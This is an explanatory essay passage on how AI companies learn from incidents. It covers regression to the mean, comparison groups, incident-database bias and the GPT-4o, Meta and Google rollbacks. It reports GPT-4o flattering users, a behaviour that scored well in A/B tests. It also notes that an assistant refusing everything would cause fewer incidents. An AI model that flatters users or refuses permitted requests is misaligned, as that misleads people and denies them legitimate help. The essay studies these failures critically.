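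The evaluators' comments suggest that the even split between GPT-4o and GPT-5 reflects different preferences more than overcorrection, although GPT-5's default may also have been colder than most people liked. One evaluator dismissed GPT-4o's praise as unnecessary, while another felt that GPT-4o had understood a vulnerability that GPT-5 missed. An even split could also occur if everyone wanted something in between and found the two models equally far from it. Comparing the warmer GPT-5 with both earlier models would help settle this. If most people want something in between, they should prefer the warmer version to both, but if there are two groups, each should still prefer its original favorite.

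OpenAI's remedies fit the second explanation better. In its first statement in April, OpenAI had already written that with 500 million weekly users, "a single default can't capture every preference", and Altman wrote on 15 August that the real solution was to let users customize ChatGPT's style. The warmer GPT-5 also drew a backlash, according to the headline of Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*.

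When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's final retirement in January 2026, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates demand because OpenAI had brought the model back only for paying subscribers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) points out. If 5% of users could select GPT-4o, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could.

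### Two features withdrawn in 2026

On 7 July 2026 Meta launched an image generator that could use photos from public Instagram accounts unless the account holders opted out. On 9 July the actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged its members to opt out, and Meta removed the feature the next day, saying it had "missed the mark", according to The Straits Times' *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash* (2026).

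Three weeks later, Google let users of Google Earth create realistic satellite images of real places with AI, then withdrew the tool after one day. Michigan Public's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026) quotes the company as saying that professionals had found useful purposes for the tool, but that people were sharing screenshots of images that seemed to break its rules. Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026) reports that Google also pointed out that the images carried watermarks and weren't visible to others in the main Google Earth. These safeguards didn't stop people from sharing screenshots outside the product.

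Meta and Google each withdrew a single feature, so unlike OpenAI, they knew which change had caused the problem. But neither learned which version would have been acceptable. SAG-AFTRA had demanded a clear opt-in, and Meta could have offered one to find out whether it would satisfy people. Google said it was working on stronger guardrails, but like the bank that stops lending, it can't observe how the public would respond while the tool is off.

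These decisions also came too fast for anyone to count failures. Acting that quickly is reasonable when the harm is serious and withdrawal has few downsides. But many rule changes follow a run of smaller incidents, and the count of those incidents can be misleading.

### Regression to the mean

Suppose a company has 100 identical features, each averaging 4 incidents a month, and the monthly counts differ only by chance. In a typical month, about five features have 8 or more incidents, with an average of about 8.7, and the company writes a new rule for each of them. The next month these features average 4, like all the others, so a rule that does nothing seems to have cut incidents by 54%.

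This is regression to the mean. When people choose a case for its extreme result, the next result will usually be less extreme, because the first was partly luck. A company that repeats the exercise for a year will write about 60 useless rules and see an improvement after most of them.

Real features do differ in how often they fail, so a high count is partly luck and partly a real problem. Let $m$ be the average count across all features, $v$ the variance of their true rates, and $x$ one feature's count this month. If incidents occur independently, a common estimate for the next month without any new rule is

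$$\frac{m^2 + v\,x}{m + v}$$

If the features are identical, $v$ is 0 and the estimate is $m$. If $m$ and $v$ are both 4, a feature with 9 incidents should have 6.5 the next month. Suppose the company adds a rule and the feature averages 5.2 incidents afterwards. The raw fall from 9 is 42%, but the rule's effect is the fall from 6.5 to 5.2, or 20%.

The company can estimate $v$ by subtracting the mean of the counts from their variance. This estimate is too high if incidents come in clusters, as when one viral post leads a hundred people to try the same trick. The clusters make the counts more variable, and the company mistakes the extra variance for lasting differences between features and corrects too little.

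Road engineers have the same problem with speed cameras, because they tend to install them where many accidents have recently happened. A University of Liverpool study, described in *Speed cameras do reduce accidents, say researchers* (2008), used an empirical Bayes method. Like the formula above, it combines a site's own record with what is typical of similar sites, which the study predicted from features such as road type and traffic level. The uncorrected fall in accidents after installation was 50%, but regression to the mean accounted for more than half of that, and the cameras' own effect was a 19% reduction. *Safety effects of fixed speed cameras* (2015) applied the same kind of correction to 223 cameras in Norway and found 22% fewer injury crashes on the stretch from 100 meters before each camera to a kilometer beyond it.

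A better baseline can avoid the problem altogether. Transport Scotland advises that the "before" period should ideally start after the decision to install a camera, since accidents in that period had no part in the decision. It adds that this rarely happens, presumably because officials don't want to leave a dangerous road without a camera for three more years. A software company can collect such a baseline sooner. If a rule takes two weeks to write and test, the company can use the incidents from those two weeks.

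Language models have a version of this problem that roads don't, because the same model can give different answers to the same request. Suppose a model fails on each of 1,000 test requests 10% of the time. In one run it fails on about 100 of them, and the developer saves these to test the next version. If the developer reruns the unchanged model on those 100 requests, it fails on about 10, an apparent improvement of 90%. A fair comparison needs new answers from both versions. Even then, the test can favor the new version, because the requests were chosen for the old version's failures and may miss the new one's weaknesses.

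The GPT-4o rollback doesn't have this weakness, because the flattery wasn't due to chance. OpenAI had replaced the model for everyone, and it could ask the old and new versions the same questions as many times as it liked.

### How to tell whether a rule worked

A comparison group solves the problem without a formula. The company finds features with 8 or more incidents, picks half of them at random to receive the new rule, and leaves the others alone for a month. Both halves have had the same bad luck, so both regress to the same extent. In the example with identical features, the averages would be:

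| | Month of selection | Next month | Apparent fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 8.7 | 4.0 | 54% |
| Useless rule | 8.7 | 4.0 | 54% |
| Rule that prevents a quarter of incidents | 8.7 | 3.0 | 65% |

The useful rule's effect is 1.0, the difference between 4.0 and 3.0, which is hard to detect with few cases. With 30 features in each half, chance alone would typically shift the difference by about 0.5, so the effect would only just stand out. The company would need a year to collect that many flagged features. Assigning the rule to random users instead would work better, because every feature would then contribute to both groups.

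Leaving some cases without a fix for comparison can be wrong. Linda Mountain of the University of Liverpool says that researchers had avoided control groups because leaving dangerous sites without speed cameras could lead to deaths. Researchers can instead compare camera sites with others that differ in known ways and adjust for the differences. An English study did this with 4,787 randomly sampled points on the road network, according to Road Safety GB's *Speed cameras deliver ‘significant reduction in road traffic accidents’*. Its "doubly robust" method models both where cameras go and how many collisions to expect. The estimate is sound if either model is right, but neither model can account for a cause that nobody recorded.

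A staggered release delays the fix for some users but eventually gives it to everyone. The company divides users into four random groups and gives the rule to one more group each week. If the rule works, incidents should fall in each group the week it receives the rule. If incidents fall in all four groups during the second week, something else caused the drop. Perhaps press coverage has faded and fewer people are trying to provoke the failure. When a company can't reach everyone at once, choosing the order at random has no downside.

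The company also needs to decide in advance what it will measure and for how long. If a rule has no effect and the company checks 20 unrelated measures, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a "significant" change at the usual 5% level. At least one measure should track what the rule might harm, such as the share of requests the assistant completes, because an assistant that refuses everything will also cause fewer incidents. Another should come from a random audit, since a rule may change how many failures people report.

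A fixed set of tests lets a developer compare versions without waiting for incidents. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI compared the ChatGPT default model of 15 August with a version updated on 3 October to respond better to people in distress. Running both on the same conversations means that a change in users can't explain any difference in the results. But OpenAI created some of the test sets for that launch, rather than before it began work on the problem.

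None of these designs can correct for a metric that counts the failure as a success. OpenAI's A/B test of the April update had a comparison group, and the flattering model still scored better.

### Which failures get on record

Companies, regulators and researchers learn about many AI failures from the press and from public databases built on press reports. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six stages a failure must pass through to enter one of these databases. Someone must detect the harm, recognize that AI caused it, record it and report it, and the database's maintainers must pick up the report and judge it to be within scope. As with complaints, failures can be lost at every stage, so one with a 90% chance of passing each stage has only a 53% chance of being included.

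Shocking chatbot answers and fatal self-driving car crashes tend to attract public attention. Mengesha and colleagues contrast these with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalizes people from certain postcodes. That harm may go unnoticed because nobody connects the individual rejections. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, likewise warns that slow-building harms, such as dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce a reportable event. None of the study's records contains a child's own account.

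Speed also varies. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, added *Google Withdraws AI Image Generator from Google Earth After Misinformation Concerns* (2026) to its incident monitor on the day Google pulled the tool.

AI incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which analyzed 1,901 incidents. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) reports that the United States accounted for 46.9% of incidents in one database, AIAAIC, and China for 5.9%. In another, the AI Incident Database, Tesla and Facebook were the most frequent deployers, with about 6% each. These shares reflect how widely people use the products and how closely reporters watch the companies, as well as how often the products fail.

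A few volunteers can also shape the record. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that one prolific contributor often submits many of the reports attached to an incident in the AI Incident Database. One such contributor described no longer adding reports when new articles offered nothing interesting or when time ran out.

Even a complete count of incidents would be hard to interpret without data on how much people use the systems. Mengesha and colleagues estimate, for example, that US conversations in which people sought support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. By their estimate, inadequate responses rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but their share fell from 60% to 33%. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 to 12, and a reader who saw only those would conclude that chatbots had become much more dangerous.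 These rough estimates apply OpenAI's figures to every chatbot, and OpenAI's failure rates came from deliberately difficult conversations, so the totals are probably too high. The paper's simulation gives a 59% probability that use rose while harm per conversation fell.

All this evidence concerns what gets recorded, and nobody has directly measured which failures lead to new rules. But a company can respond only to failures it knows about, and the public can press for changes only after hearing about a failure. The OpenAI, Meta and Google cases all involved well-known products and failures that anyone could demonstrate with a screenshot. If rules mostly follow such cases, they will protect people less well from failures like the postcode one.

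The record of corrections is selective too. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) classifies responses to incidents using 9,705 news articles, and notes that companies seldom publish internal fixes such as retraining or better monitoring. A regulator looking for what worked elsewhere will therefore find mostly withdrawals, apologies and lawsuits, even if internal fixes work better.

### What only real use reveals

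The argument for learning from incidents is that developers can't test for everything in advance. OpenAI says that real use helps it spot subtle problems, such as changes in tone, and learn what matters most to users. It had also underestimated how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. Flattery does more damage in personal advice than in a reply to a request to reformat a table. Test questions based on the previous year's use would have included too few requests for such advice.

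One well-documented incident proves that a failure can happen, even if the person who reported it is unusual. Selection bias becomes a problem when a company uses reported incidents to judge how common a failure is or whether a fix reduced it. The public failure in April 2025 led OpenAI to create a test for sycophancy, and the company then estimated how common sycophancy was from a random sample of responses rather than from reported incidents.

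The April case supports the argument only in part, because OpenAI already knew about the risk. Its staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its expert testers had sensed that something was wrong. But the company had no release test for sycophancy, and it let good metrics outweigh the testers' doubts. It could have fixed both problems without exposing the public to the update.

OpenAI plans to offer some updates to volunteers for feedback before a full release. This should expose failures that people notice quickly and dislike. It is less likely to expose flattery, which users in the April A/B test enjoyed, or a dependence on the chatbot that builds up over months.
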